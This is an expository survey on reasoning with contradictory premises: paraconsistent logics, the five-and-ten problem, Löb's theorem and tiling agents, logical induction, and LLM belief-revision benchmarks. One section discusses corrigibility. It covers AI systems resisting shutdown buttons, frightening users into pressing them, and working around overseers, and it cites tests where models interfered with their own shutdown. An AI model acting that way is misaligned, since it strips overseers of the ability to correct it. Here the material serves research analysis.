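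LFI1 can also define a stronger "if", which fails whenever a is a glut and b is simply false. If the clinic writes its rule with this "if", b follows from a without any marks. But reasoning backwards fails, so the rule and "it is not addictive" no longer imply "it is not an opioid". Beall (2013), in *Free of Detachment*, observes that defenders of gluts have looked for a satisfactory conditional for some forty years. Many attempts ran into Curry's paradox, which uses sentences such as "if this sentence is true, then the moon is made of cheese". Sentences about their own truth occur in theories of truth but not in clinic notes.

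### Reasoning from the parts that fit together

In 1970, Nicholas Rescher and Ruth Manor instead kept every classical rule and restricted which premises a reasoner may use together. A maximal consistent subset is a consistent set of premises that becomes inconsistent if any other premise is added. The premises {p, ¬p, q} have two of them, {p, q} and {¬p, q}. A sentence follows from the premises if at least one maximal consistent subset classically implies it.

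So p, ¬p, "p and q" and "¬p and q" all follow. But "p and ¬p" and ¬q do not, because no consistent subset implies either of them. Adjunction, the rule that joins two separate sentences into one with "and", therefore fails.

The clinic's notes have three maximal consistent subsets, each of which leaves out one of the conflicting notes and keeps c. Disjunctive syllogism still works, so b follows from {a, ¬a ∨ b, c}. The opposite conclusion, ¬b, also follows, because {a, ¬b, c} contains it. These subsets resemble the remainders of belief revision, but the reasoner can draw conclusions from each without choosing between them.

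Stanisław Jaśkowski had used a similar idea in 1948 to model discussions. A discussion as a whole can contain both p and ¬p even though each participant is consistent and nobody believes "p and not p". Schotch and Jennings later measured how inconsistent a set of premises is by the smallest number of consistent parts it can be divided into, which is two for the clinic's notes. On their stricter definition, a sentence follows only if every division of the notes into two consistent parts includes a part that implies it. So b does not follow, because the notes can be divided into {a, c} and {¬a ∨ b, ¬b}, and neither part implies b.

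Both methods treat the parts as sealed off from each other, which is too strict for some successful science. In the early calculus, to find the slope of x², mathematicians increased x by a tiny amount dx and computed

((x + dx)² − x²) / dx = 2x + dx

To find the slope of x², early users of calculus divided by dx, which requires that dx is not zero. They then dropped the remaining dx as if it were zero, and got the correct answer, 2x. Brown and Priest (2004), in *Chunk and permeate, a paraconsistent inference strategy. Part I*, model this by splitting the theory into consistent chunks, none of which contains both assumptions, and limiting what may pass between them. One chunk contains "dx is not zero" and produces the equation for the slope. Only that equation passes to another chunk, where the assumption "dx is zero" simplifies it to 2x.

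In general, each chunk Σᵢ starts with its own classical consequences, and a filter ρ(j, i) lists the sentences that may pass from chunk j to chunk i. At each round,

Σᵢⁿ⁺¹ = Cn(Σᵢⁿ ∪ ⋃ⱼ (Σⱼⁿ ∩ ρ(j, i)))

Each chunk receives the sentences that the filter lets through, and is then closed under classical logic. The theory's conclusions are the sentences that eventually reach one designated chunk.

In the clinic example, suppose the pharmacology folder contains {a, ¬a ∨ b} and the patient leaflet contains {¬b, c}. If only the drug's class (a) may pass from the folder to the leaflet, the leaflet ends up with a, ¬b and c, which are consistent. If "it is addictive" (b) may pass as well, the leaflet contains both b and ¬b, and since each chunk uses classical rules, it then implies everything. Brown and Priest's account has to specify such a filter, whereas Lewis's account of his own fragmented beliefs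 about Princeton did not. Brown and Priest prove results about when the chunks stay consistent, but someone still has to design the chunks and the filter for each theory, which is much easier if they know where the conflict lies.

Some inconsistent theories are worth the effort of reasoning with them. In Niels Bohr's model of the atom, electrons orbit the nucleus without losing energy, but the model also used Maxwell's equations, which require orbiting electrons to radiate energy. Physicists did not infer arbitrary claims about electrons from this contradiction. Benham, Mortensen and Priest discuss Paul Dirac's delta function, which is zero everywhere except at one point but has an area of one beneath it. A consistent theory of the function took 30 years to develop and was considerably more complicated.

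### Assuming consistency until it fails

Most reasoning involves no contradiction, so Priest also proposed minimally inconsistent LP, which behaves as classically as the premises allow. It takes the assignments under which all the premises hold and discards any that makes gluts of all the same basic sentences as another of them and at least one more. A conclusion follows if it holds under every remaining assignment.

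The two notes a and ¬a ∨ b can both hold without any gluts (a = 1, b = 1), so every assignment with a glut drops out and b follows. This removes the worst drawback of LP. Once someone adds ¬b, at least one of a and b must be a glut. If a is the glut, b can be 0, so the pharmacist has to withdraw the conclusion that the drug is addictive. Her reasoning on other subjects stays classical. For example, if she knows that the clinic closes on Sundays or Mondays and that it does not close on Mondays, she can still infer that it closes on Sundays.

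Adaptive logics, which Diderik Batens pioneered, apply the same policy as an argument proceeds. In an example adapted from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy to the clinic, the notes contain a and ¬a ∨ b but not ¬b. They also say that addictive drugs go in the locked cabinet, that this drug is not in the cabinet, and that it is either in the cabinet or on the open shelf. The pharmacist first concludes that the drug is on the shelf. She then works out from a and ¬a ∨ b that it is addictive and so must be in the cabinet, which contradicts the notes. No premise has changed, but she withdraws her conclusion about the shelf because it relied on the notes being consistent about the cabinet.

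Priest proved that if a theory does not imply every sentence under LP, it does not do so under his stronger version, minimally inconsistent LP, either. He called this result Reassurance. Beall (2012) replies in *Why Priest's reassurance is not reassuring* that a theory can imply something untrue without implying everything. Suppose that p really is both true and false, and that a theory contains only "p and not p, or Priest is a scrambled egg". The theory is true because of its first half. But minimally inconsistent LP favours assignments without gluts, so under it the theory implies that Priest is a scrambled egg.

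The objection is strong against a dialetheist, who thinks such a p exists, but much weaker against the pharmacist. She thinks no contradiction is true, so if she accepted that odd sentence, she would have to accept its second half.

### Counting how many premises are true

None of these methods measures how strongly the notes support a conclusion. Kido and Okamoto (2020), in *Bayes Meets Entailment and Prediction*, do so with probabilities. To avoid dividing by zero when premises conflict, they assume that the reasoner reads each sentence correctly with a probability μ slightly below 1. If k of n premises are true in a world, the probability of the premises in that world is

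μᵏ (1 − μ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

As μ approaches 1, the worlds where the most premises are true outweigh the rest. If some worlds make every premise true, only those count, and the conclusions with probability 1 are the classical ones. If no world does, the reasoner considers the worlds where the most premises are true.

No world makes all four of the clinic's notes true, but three kinds of world make three of them true. The drug is an addictive opioid in the first, a non-addictive opioid in the second, and neither an opioid nor addictive in the third. The clinic opens at nine in all three. If the three kinds are equally likely to begin with, the probability is 1 that the clinic opens at nine, 2/3 that the drug is an opioid, and 1/3 that it is addictive. A contradiction consisting only of b and ¬b does not change the probability of any other sentence.

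The result depends on how the notes are written, as it did for belief bases. In Kido and Okamoto's example, the three premises a, b and ¬b give a probability of 1 to a. Merging the first two into "a and b" lowers it to 2/3, and merging all three lowers it to 1/2, the same as having no premises. Repeating a rule also changes the result. If someone at the clinic adds the rule about opioids again in different words, the probability that the drug is addictive rises from 1/3 to 1/2, although the notes contain no new information.

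### Contradictions that come and go

Most of these logics describe what follows from a fixed set of premises, however long it takes to work out. Anderson, Gomaa and colleagues, in *On the reasoning of real-world agents*, start instead from the fact that reasoning takes time. In their active logic, the agent's beliefs change step by step, and a belief carries over to the next step unless its negation is also present. With the clinic's notes:

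- At step 0 the agent believes a, a → b, ¬b and c.
- At step 1 it has derived b, so it now believes both b and ¬b.
- At step 2 it records contra(b, ¬b, 1), meaning that these two beliefs were in conflict at step 1. Neither of them carries over.

The record is itself a belief, so the agent can reason about the conflict and try to repair it, or avoid the two conflicting beliefs for a while. Anderson and colleagues prove that explosion is not a sound rule in this logic, and that an agent with consistent beliefs about the world can eventually reach exactly the classical conclusions about it. They model an agent that hasn't noticed a contradiction as not yet realising that two occurrences of a sentence are the same sentence, so its beliefs seem consistent to it.

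Recording a contradiction does not resolve it. The agent still believes a and a → b at step 1, so under these rules it can derive b again at step 2, but ¬b is gone because nothing else supports it. Unless the agent also suspends a or a → b, it ends up favouring b by accident. Anderson and colleagues also assume a single agent in an unchanging world.

Ongaratto and van Ditmarsch (July 2026) combined paraconsistent logic with dynamic epistemic logic in *The Dynamic Turn in Paraconsistency*. They focus on "provisional" contradictions, which later information can resolve and which come from faulty instruments, unfinished theories or simple mistakes. They do not regard these as true contradictions.

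Ongaratto and van Ditmarsch's main example comes from bluffing in a card game. Anne doesn't know whether Cath holds the clubs card. Cath tells her that she does, and then that she does not. In the classical version of the logic, these announcements leave Anne with no possible worlds, so she believes everything. Ongaratto and van Ditmarsch use LFI1, which allows an additional state where "Cath holds clubs" is a glut, meaning that the sentence and its negation both hold. That state therefore survives both announcements. Anne then knows that she has conflicting information about the card, and her other beliefs remain intact.

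In a version with another listener, Bill, Cath announces that she does not hold clubs and then privately tells Bill whether the announcement was reliable. Anne learns only that Bill knows whether it was. Bill then challenges Cath to show her card, and it is a spade. An update replaces the conflicting value of "Cath holds clubs" with plain "false", so Anne and Bill both know that Cath does not hold clubs and that their information about this is consistent again.

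The logic represents this repair, but the answer comes from looking at the card. Whoever builds the model must also specify which value the update writes. When Ongaratto and van Ditmarsch add Cath to the model as an agent who knows her own card, she has no possible worlds in the contradictory state, so she formally knows every sentence, which is the problem Anne avoided. They suggest ways to make Cath consistent again but leave the details to future work.

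### Which note should the pharmacist act on?

All of these methods can keep the contradiction from affecting conclusions about the opening hours. The pharmacist also has to decide whether to put a warning on the drug's label, and the methods give different answers to that question.

| Method applied to the four notes | "It is addictive" | "It is not addictive" |
|---|---|---|
| LP | does not follow | follows |
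| LFI1, with a marked as consistent | follows | follows |
| LFI1, with b marked as consistent | does not follow | follows |
| Maximal consistent subsets | follows | follows |
| Minimally inconsistent LP | does not follow | follows |
| Chunk and permeate, answering from the folder | follows | does not follow, if nothing passes in |
| Bayesian paraconsistent entailment | probability 1/3 | probability 2/3 |

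When only "it is not addictive" follows, the pharmacist has little reason to leave the warning off. In LP and its minimally inconsistent version, that sentence follows because someone wrote it down, whereas "it is addictive" has to be derived from two other notes. Another clinic with equally conflicting evidence could have written down "it is addictive" and left the opposite to be derived, which would have reversed the results. The methods limit what the pharmacist may infer from the conflict, but they don't identify which note is wrong.

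Beall replies in his 2013 paper that nobody should expect a logic to do this. Following the philosopher Gilbert Harman, he separates logic, which studies what follows from what, from the theory of how people should change their minds. Logic only limits the options. In LP, the premises a and ¬a ∨ b leave a choice between b and "a and not a". It would be irrational to accept the premises and reject both options, but LP gives no reason to prefer either one.

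People then make the choice by a principle from outside logic, which is to reject contradictions. They reject "a and not a", so they accept b. On this account, ordinary inferences by modus ponens have always depended on this principle as well as on logic. Beall supports this with a general result. If a conclusion follows classically from some premises, then it follows in LP from the same premises that either the conclusion holds or at least one basic sentence in the premises is a glut. Anyone who rejects all the glut options can therefore reason classically.

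This is a convincing answer to the complaint that LP is too weak for everyday use. It helps less with the clinic's notes, which do conflict. The notes a, ¬a ∨ b and ¬b leave two options, "a and not a" and "b and not b", and the pharmacist cannot reject both while accepting all the notes. She must either accept a contradiction for now or give up a note. Beall allows exceptions to the principle of rejecting contradictions, and says that reasoners must balance keeping their existing beliefs against making them more coherent. Belief revision tries to describe much the same balance by ranking beliefs by entrenchment, but it too needs outside input, in this case the ranking.

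Classical logic is no better a guide, since it lets the pharmacist derive both answers and every other statement as well. A paraconsistent logic at least keeps the rest of her notes usable while she phones the manufacturer. If she has to print the label before anyone answers, she also needs to compare the harm each mistake could do, and a missing warning about addiction is probably worse than an unnecessary one.

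## Theory: what contradictions do to agents that act on their reasoning

A pharmacist with contradictory notes can put the label aside and phone someone. Logicians also study a simpler kind of agent that acts as soon as it has a proof. It has some axioms, a goal G and a list of possible actions, and it searches for a proof of

A → G

where A stands for "the agent takes this action". It takes the first action for which it finds such a proof.

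Suppose an agent of this kind runs the clinic's dispensary. Its goal is that no patient comes to harm, and its axioms include the four notes about the drug. The steps that proved the clinic does not open at nine also prove "if I hand out this drug, no patient comes to harm". They prove the same about handing out ten times the dose and about locking the patients in. The agent's action then depends only on which proof its search finds first.

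A paraconsistent logic such as LP would block these proofs. But an agent that acts on proofs can go badly wrong even when its axioms are consistent.

### The five-and-ten problem

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, describe an agent that can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and wants as much money as possible. It knows its own source code and the code of its small universe, which pays out whichever bill it takes. It looks for a proof of a sentence of the form

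"If I take the 5, I get x, and if I take the 10, I get y"

where x and y can be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof in which x is greater than y, it takes the 5. Otherwise it takes the 10. This looks safe, yet an agent with enough time to search always takes the 5.

The trouble arises because classical logic counts "if p then q" as true whenever p is false, whatever q is. So if the agent in fact takes the 5, "if I take the 10, I get $0" and "if I take the 10, I get a million dollars" are both true, and neither helps it decide which to take.

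Let P be the sentence "if I take the 5, I get $5, and if I take the 10, I get $0". If P had a proof, the agent would find it and take the 5, which would make both halves of P true. The agent can therefore prove that if P is provable, then P is true. By Löb's theorem, this is enough to prove P, so the agent finds a proof and takes the 5.

LP does not get rid of the worthless conditional "if I take the 10, I get $0". In LP, this conditional means "I don't take the 10, or I get $0", which follows from "I don't take the 10".

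Demski and Garrabrant consider several repairs. In one, the agent looks for any proof about what its actions lead to, shortest first, and then takes the better action. That works in this tiny universe, but in a universe that does the same thing with more complicated code, the shortest proof is again spurious.

The agent could use probabilities instead, but if it is certain that it won't take the 10, the expected payoff of taking it is 0/0, the same division by zero that stopped the pharmacist who was certain of b. If the agent is slightly uncertain, the expected payoff is defined but still not sensible. For example, an agent that always turns left might reason that it would only turn right if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits, and then avoid turning right because damaged circuits are dangerous.

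An agent could also occasionally try each action at random. This often works, but a one-off action can have different results from a habit. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent applying to be a security guard, with an interviewer who can read its code. The interviewer may overlook a rare random theft but won't hire an agent that steals as a policy, so the random thefts make stealing look better than it is.

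People have no trouble taking the $10. If asked what would have to be true for them to take the $5, someone might answer "I'd have to be blind". The answer is absurd but harmless, because they still take the $10. Demski and Garrabrant don't expect intelligent machines to have trouble either. They think the example shows that nobody has a good theory of how an agent should reason about actions it won't take.

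### Löb's theorem and trust in a successor

Write □P for "P is provable". Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb published in 1955, is

□(□P → P) → □P

By Löb's theorem, if a theory can prove that a proof of P would make P true, then it can prove P. According to *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024), the theorem needs self-referential sentences and three rules about provability. The first is that if the theory proves X, it can also prove that X is provable. The second is that the theory can prove that if "X implies Y" and X are both provable, so is Y. The third is that the theory can prove the statement "if X is provable, then it is provable that X is provable."

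The proof uses a sentence S equivalent to "if S is provable, then P", which is similar to the sentence in Curry's paradox. The proof assumes that the theory proves □P → P.

1. If S is provable, then so is the equivalent sentence □S → P.
2. If S is provable, then □S is provable too. Together with step 1, this makes P provable, so □S → □P.
3. By assumption □P → P, so □S → P.
4. That is exactly what S states, so the theory has now proved S.
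5. It can therefore prove □S, and by step 3 it can prove P.

By Löb's theorem, a theory that could prove "if 0 = 1 is provable, it is true" could also prove 0 = 1, so no consistent theory of this kind can prove even that statement about itself. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) concludes that a proof system can show that its own proofs are reliable only for statements it can already prove. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* finds the same problem in the standard logics of knowledge and belief, which become inconsistent once agents can form sentences about their own beliefs. It proposes two replacements that avoid Löb's theorem.

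This matters for an agent that wants to build a successor. The Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, calls an agent "tiling" if it creates similar or slightly better versions of itself, which do the same in turn. Suppose a parent has axioms T and considers switching on a child that also acts on proofs in T. The parent can check that the child will take an action B only after proving B → G. To conclude that G will then come about, it needs

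□(B → G) → (B → G)

By Löb's theorem, it can prove this only for actions where it can prove B → G itself. It would have to check every decision in advance, which leaves little reason to have a child. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) applies this problem, called the Löbian obstacle, to a machine that aims to rewrite its own code. The machine would try to establish that everything it proves afterwards will be true, but it can't establish this even about its present reasoning.

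A parent agent can trust a child agent with weaker axioms, but each generation may then be able to prove less than the last. *Paradoxes of rational agency* describes two ways to construct an endless chain of agents in which no agent's deductive power falls below a set level. It also suggests letting the second agent think but not act, which for a self-modifying machine could mean limiting which parts of its code it may rewrite. A commenter on the *Walkthrough of the Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI paper* proposes that the parent check only that the child will act on proofs in the theory T and pass this rule on to its own children, but adds that no descendant could then improve its logic.

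### The draft on paraconsistent tiling agents

Another response is to change the logic so that Löb's theorem fails. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* page lists a "very early draft" on this from about 2015, by the user IAFF-User-4. The draft replaces ordinary arithmetic with PA⋆, a version built on LP.

PA⋆ can prove its own truth schema, which states for every sentence X that X is true if and only if X. Classical arithmetic can't contain this schema, because the liar sentence ("this sentence is not true") would produce a contradiction from which every sentence follows. In PA⋆ the liar sentence is a glut, meaning it is both true and false, but this contradiction doesn't make every sentence provable. PA⋆ can also prove that whatever it proves is true, so a parent agent can vouch for a child agent that uses the same axioms.

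Since PA⋆ doesn't prove every sentence, Löb's theorem must fail in it. When a reader asked which step of the theorem's proof goes wrong, IAFF User 4 called that answer "somewhat unsatisfactory" and was unsure of a better one. The self-referring sentence S may not exist in the required form, or the problem may be LP's "if". The second explanation would be awkward for the proposal, because a parent that knows "the child has proved B → G" and "if the child has proved it, it is true" still needs modus ponens to conclude B → G, and modus ponens is unreliable in LP. IAFF User 4 was open to using a stronger "if", but warned that many versions are vulnerable to Curry's paradox.

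Commenters in the *Tiling Agents* thread raised two larger objections. One is that an agent may prove it will succeed and still fail. In the procrastination paradox, an agent has to press a button once, on any day. Each day it proves that tomorrow's version of itself will make sure the button gets pressed, so it never presses the button. The commenter who raised this objection asked whether PA⋆ agents are sure to do better than agents using arithmetic plus an axiom that the resulting system is consistent. That system is inconsistent by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, so its agents can prove that any action works. IAFF User 4 replied to other comments but not to this one.

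The other objection is that an agent might prove both that an action reaches the goal and that it doesn't. The draft suggested that the agent could do something else "upon realizing the contradiction". A commenter pointed out that nothing in the formalism realizes anything, because the agent simply acts when it has a proof of A → G. The commenter considered requiring a proof of

(A → G) ∧ ¬(A → ¬G)

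but doubted that a paraconsistent logic can express "consistently reaches the goal". IAFF User 4 thought the condition might work, since it asks only that A → G be true and not also false, and LP has a value for that. Without it, agents would be willing to take actions that they can prove will fail.

LP's truth tables support the doubt. If A has the value 1 and G the value ½, then A → G, A → ¬G and the negation of A → ¬G all have the value ½. The condition therefore holds, but so does the sentence that the action fails. No sentence of LP can rule this out, because if every basic sentence is a glut, every compound sentence is one too. LFI1's consistency operator could express the condition, but it also allows a sentence stating that it is itself simply false, and none of the three values fits that sentence. So the draft avoids the obstacle posed by Löb's theorem, but the agent has no reliable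 way to tell a plan that works from one that both works and fails.

### Logical induction

Löb's theorem is about proofs, but a reasoner could act on estimates instead. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* considers a program that estimates a quantity from the arguments it has seen and revises the estimate when it sees more. Nothing like Löb's theorem seems to stop such a program from changing its estimate merely on learning that an argument exists. It might even conclude, subject to revision, that the usual axioms of mathematics are almost surely consistent, although those axioms can't prove their own consistency.

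*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives a full theory of this sort. Its reasoner assigns every mathematical sentence a probability each day, while a slow process proves theorems one after another. The paper treats these probabilities as prices at which traders may buy and sell shares in sentences. A share pays $1 if its sentence is true, and a share in a sentence with probability 0.6 costs 60 cents.

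Suppose a share that pays $1 if "the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7" is true sells for 60 cents, and so does a share in its negation. A trader who sells one of each receives $1.20 and will owe exactly $1, for a certain profit of 20 cents. Repeating this daily makes $1.40 in a week, and the profit grows without limit if the prices never change.

The logical induction criterion allows the first and forbids the second. Let Tᵢ(P) be the trader's purchases and sales on day i, and let PC(Dₙ) be the worlds that fit everything proved by day n. The trader exploits the market if the set

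{ W(Σᵢ≤ₙ Tᵢ(P)) : n ≥ 1, W ∈ PC(Dₙ) }

has a lower limit but no upper one. The set contains every value the trader's holdings could plausibly have on any day, so an exploiter risks a finite amount and can gain without bound. A logical inductor is a computable sequence of prices that no efficient trader can exploit, where "efficient" means that the trader's daily computing time grows only as a polynomial in the number of days.

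On any given day, the beliefs may contradict each other. But if the reasoner keeps making the same kind of mistake about new sentences, and an efficient program can detect it, a trader can profit each time, so the reasoner must learn to stop. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the prices converge and are fully consistent in the limit. They also prove that the reasoner learns to believe the theorems in any efficiently generated list, often long before anyone has proved them.

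The method also handles self-reference, such as a sentence that is true if and only if its own price is below 50 cents. At 40 cents the sentence is true, so everyone should buy it, and at 60 cents it is false, so everyone should sell. Garrabrant and colleagues require traders to change their orders gradually as prices change, so there is always a price in between at which they do neither. Their reasoner also learns to trust its own future beliefs and the consistency of its axioms, which it can do because it never has to prove that they are right.

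*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) calls logical induction a partial solution. The algorithm is far too slow to use, most of its guarantees hold only in the long run, and it includes no method for choosing which questions to reason about. It also doesn't specify how an agent should act, and Demski and Garrabrant note that reasoning with probabilities doesn't reliably produce sensible choices in problems like the five-and-ten.

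The criterion also allows inconsistent probabilities, but it becomes trivial when the premises are inconsistent. If the process that proves theorems produced the clinic's notes, no world would fit them. From that day on, no trader's holdings would have a plausible value, so no trader could exploit the market and any prices would meet the criterion. Garrabrant and colleagues would like a reasoner to handle impossible suppositions as mathematicians do. When asked what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false, mathematicians talk about elliptic curves instead of answering "everything". Garrabrant and colleagues write that it is "interesting but unclear" whether logical inductors can do this.

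### "222 + 222 = 555" and the flat Earth

In a logical inductor, traders profit from inconsistent beliefs until the prices change. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argue that any highly capable mind will contain machinery with a similar effect, so a false belief won't stay isolated in it for long. They expect the mind to lose the false belief without the contradiction ruining the rest of it.

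Their arithmetic example comes from MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons for pessimism that Yudkowsky published in June 2022. He used it as an analogy for training an AI to be corrigible, meaning willing to let people correct it or shut it down. Yudkowsky compares this to taking a system that has learned the general structure of arithmetic and training it to answer 555 to this one sum. This might work on familiar problems, but he expects the exception to break on new ones.

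The exception, 222 + 222 = 555, is unstable because the ordinary rules still give 444, so 444 = 555. Subtracting 444 from both sides and dividing by 111 gives 0 = 1. A system could avoid this by treating the sum as a special case, but to count two crates of 222 apples it would need another way to reach 444, such as adding 221 and 223. It might then answer "555" when asked but use 444 in all its plans, which would mean its developers had changed its answer but not its belief.

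In *Smart AIs Spot Lies and Opportunities*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that training a young AI only on flat-Earth texts might make it really believe that the Earth is flat. But they argue that a scientist who forgot that the Earth is round would rediscover it from the way ships sink below the horizon, the motions of the planets, and shadows like those Eratosthenes used to measure the Earth's circumference. Even someone whose neurons couldn't form that conclusion might notice that something was wrong. Physicists noticed a tiny anomaly in Mercury's orbit, which helped Einstein replace Newton's theory, and the anomalies in a flat-Earth theory are much larger.

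They write that a civilisation with a deep understanding of minds could presumably build such a mind, but not with anything like today's methods.

### From false beliefs to accepting correction

Yudkowsky and Soares then extend the argument from beliefs to goals. Just as a false belief makes an AI worse at prediction, letting people change its goals makes it worse at achieving the goals it has now. An AI that can work around a supplier's delay would use the same abilities to work around an overseer who gets in its way.

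*Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, which reprints more of the book's online material, describes attempts to design an exception in which the AI pursues a goal U₁ until someone presses a button, and U₂ afterwards. U₂ might be shutting down cleanly. An AI that cares only about U₁ will stop people from pressing the button. An AI with a combined goal, which counts U₁ if nobody presses the button and U₂ if somebody does, will try to get the button pressed whenever U₂ is easier to satisfy, and stop people from pressing it whenever U₁ is easier. Scaling the two goals so that both look equally good to the AI works only until the next setback makes U₁ look worse.

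Another repair in effect makes the AI believe that nobody can ever press the button. This isolated false belief distorts the AI's plans. If the AI arranges to frighten its user into pressing the button after every setback, it will conclude that setbacks can't happen, because it believes the button presses that would follow them are impossible.

### The premises, and the replies to them

The argument has three premises, and one could accept some without the others. The first is that a capable AI's beliefs come from general machinery rather than a table of separate facts. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that even chess was far too big for a table, and the world is bigger still. This is convincing for arithmetic and the shape of the Earth, but less so for the clinic's opening hours, which a system more or less has to memorise.

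The second premise is that this machinery detects anomalies and corrects them. Detecting an anomaly is easier than knowing which belief to give up. An AI would reject a flat Earth because so many independent observations count against it. If a developer falsely told it that a clinic opened at ten on one day in 1987, it would probably never find conflicting evidence. The false beliefs developers might find useful fall between these two cases. Yudkowsky and Soares mention the hope of tricking an AI into thinking it is in a simulation. How long that belief would last presumably depends on how much evidence the AI could gather.

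The third premise is that goals behave like beliefs. *AGI Ruin* itself contains an objection to this. Yudkowsky writes that reality "hits back" at a wrong belief, because the belief leads to wrong predictions, but that nothing similar corrects a utility function. He adds that many different sets of goals are stable. If so, no observation would show an AI that it was mistaken to value being corrected, in the way that a ship sinking below the horizon shows that the Earth is round.

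Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that accepting correction gets in the way of an AI's other goals, and that the AI can discover this fact about the world. This answer is fair if willingness to be corrected is added on top of other goals, but weaker if deference is among the things the AI most wants, because then there is no separate goal for it to obstruct. The failed designs for the button are some evidence that deference is hard to specify. But they came from a small research effort, and *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* grants that nobody has exhausted the possibilities.

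*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* offers a reason to think training could make deference central. Yudkowsky and Soares often compare AI training to natural selection, which produced humans who don't care about spreading their genes. But natural selection couldn't aim human motives directly at genetic fitness. Current AIs, by contrast, grasp ideas such as honesty and helpfulness early in training, so these ideas are more likely to shape what the AIs want, although an AI can understand honesty without caring about it.

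A critical reply to *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* also cites tests in which models interfered with their own shutdown to finish a task. The models stopped resisting entirely when the researchers told them that allowing shutdown mattered more than the task. This suggests that these models were confused about priorities rather than protecting a goal. The result is weaker evidence about future systems, since *AGI Ruin* predicts that many lines of reasoning against correction will appear only at high levels of intelligence.

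The two halves of the argument are therefore very different to test. For beliefs, Yudkowsky and Soares predict that falsehoods will gradually get harder to maintain as an AI becomes more capable. The effect should be strongest for claims that conflict with many other things the AI can observe or work out, and weakest for claims that have almost no bearing on anything else. Researchers can check this now by implanting false claims in models of different sizes and letting them reason for longer. For correction, they predict that an AI trained to defer will do so in familiar situations but, once it is capable enough, will fail to in unfamiliar ones. They would expect today's models to behave well whether or not this second prediction is correct.

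## Tests in the prompt: how models revise when told something new

The easiest way to study revision in a language model is to leave its weights unchanged and put everything in the prompt. The model reads some premises, then a statement that conflicts with them, and answers questions about what now holds. Researchers compare the answers with a standard they chose beforehand, which may be a set of postulates, the output of a small logic program, or a rule that the model should decline to answer. The choice matters because logicians disagree on how to treat even the clinic's four notes.

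### Scoring models against the postulates

*AGM-Bench* (2026) tests seven language models on 2,400 synthetic scenarios. It uses all of AGM's six basic postulates except Closure, as well as the Darwiche–Pearl postulates for repeated revision. It also tests "Preservation", which it describes as the stability of unrelated beliefs.

All seven models satisfied Success and Consistency at high rates, meaning that they usually accepted the new information and kept their beliefs consistent. But they systematically violated Inclusion and Preservation by changing more than the new information required. An example of such collateral change would be a pharmacist who hears that the drug is not addictive and also stops believing that the clinic opens at nine.

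When they had to revise repeatedly, the models kept some claims that had been retracted and gave up others that the new evidence did not affect. The benchmark's reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, did better than ordinary chat models on a single revision but got worse faster over a series of revisions. Both came out in January 2025 and are much weaker than today's best models, which may not show the same pattern.

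A perfect score may be impossible, because preservation seems very similar to Parikh's axiom P, which no AGM revision function can satisfy together with the Darwiche–Pearl postulates. If the benchmark's version is as strong as Parikh's, some violations are unavoidable, though that would hardly justify keeping a retracted claim.

Newer models still have some trouble with the idea behind Extensionality, that wording should make no difference. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) tests models on 350 families of logically equivalent questions. With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.4-mini answered 98.9 percent of the original questions correctly but was consistent across the rewordings in only 60.3 percent of families. It did worst on the contrapositive, which turns "if it is an opioid, it is addictive" into "if it is not addictive, it is not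 an opioid". Reasoning raised its consistency to 85.4 percent. The larger GPT-5.4 scored 86.6 percent with or without reasoning.

Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Models Change Their Minds?*, avoid arguments about the standard by using puzzles with a short list of hypotheses. A program can then work out exactly which hypotheses the evidence still allows. In one kind of puzzle, the model has to find a rule about triples of numbers. Suppose the candidates are:

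- the numbers ascend
- their sum is above 10
- their range is at most 5

The model is first told that (3, 8, 1) breaks the rule. This excludes the second candidate, because the numbers add up to 12. A later message corrects the first and states that (3, 8, 1) follows the rule. The model should now restore the second candidate and drop the other two.

Qwen3.5-9B, a fairly small model, failed 60 percent of the puzzles that included a correction. It also failed 47 percent of those where later evidence was redundant and should not have changed its answer. In 84 percent of a third set, it solved the puzzle but got it wrong when the prompt included irrelevant text, such as an appeal to authority. The scoring is strict, because a puzzle counts as failed if any of three attempts is wrong. In a pilot study with irrelevant text, the larger models GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3.5-Plus had error rates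 between 20 and 47 percent.

Failures became more common as the gap between the bad evidence and its correction grew. When Xu and colleagues asked the model to rank all the hypotheses, those that a correction should have restored often stayed near the bottom. Telling Qwen3.5-9B to keep track of the valid evidence made it slightly worse at handling corrections. Training it with rewards for matching the program's answer cut its failures on corrections from 60 to 8 percent. Failures caused by irrelevant text fell from 84 to 19 percent, although the training contained no such text. Poor revision therefore depends at least partly on how a model is trained.

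### Premises that contradict each other

Bao, Fu and Witbrock (2025), in *Conflict-Aware Fusion*, gave GPT-4o the premises A → B, A and ¬B, which have the same form as the clinic's first three notes. The model often flagged the inconsistency when it checked the premises, but still concluded B from the first two.

Under Bao and colleagues' scoring rule, a model should stop at a contradiction and answer "False" to every question. GPT-4o gave that answer to 56 percent of 800 questions. This score is a poor measure of whether a contradiction stays local, because the rule would penalise a model for still affirming facts unaffected by the contradiction, such as that the clinic opens at nine.

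*The Logic Chain Breaking Point* found a similar pattern in 16 models with publicly available weights. Most of them could follow a chain of 128 "if … then" steps with almost no errors. All 16 were then given a five-step chain and a premise that contradicted its second step. The seven models tuned to give short, direct answers almost never chose "Indeterminate", and usually answered "True" as if the contradicting premise were absent. The nine reasoning models chose "Indeterminate" between 7.5 and 72.5 percent of the time.

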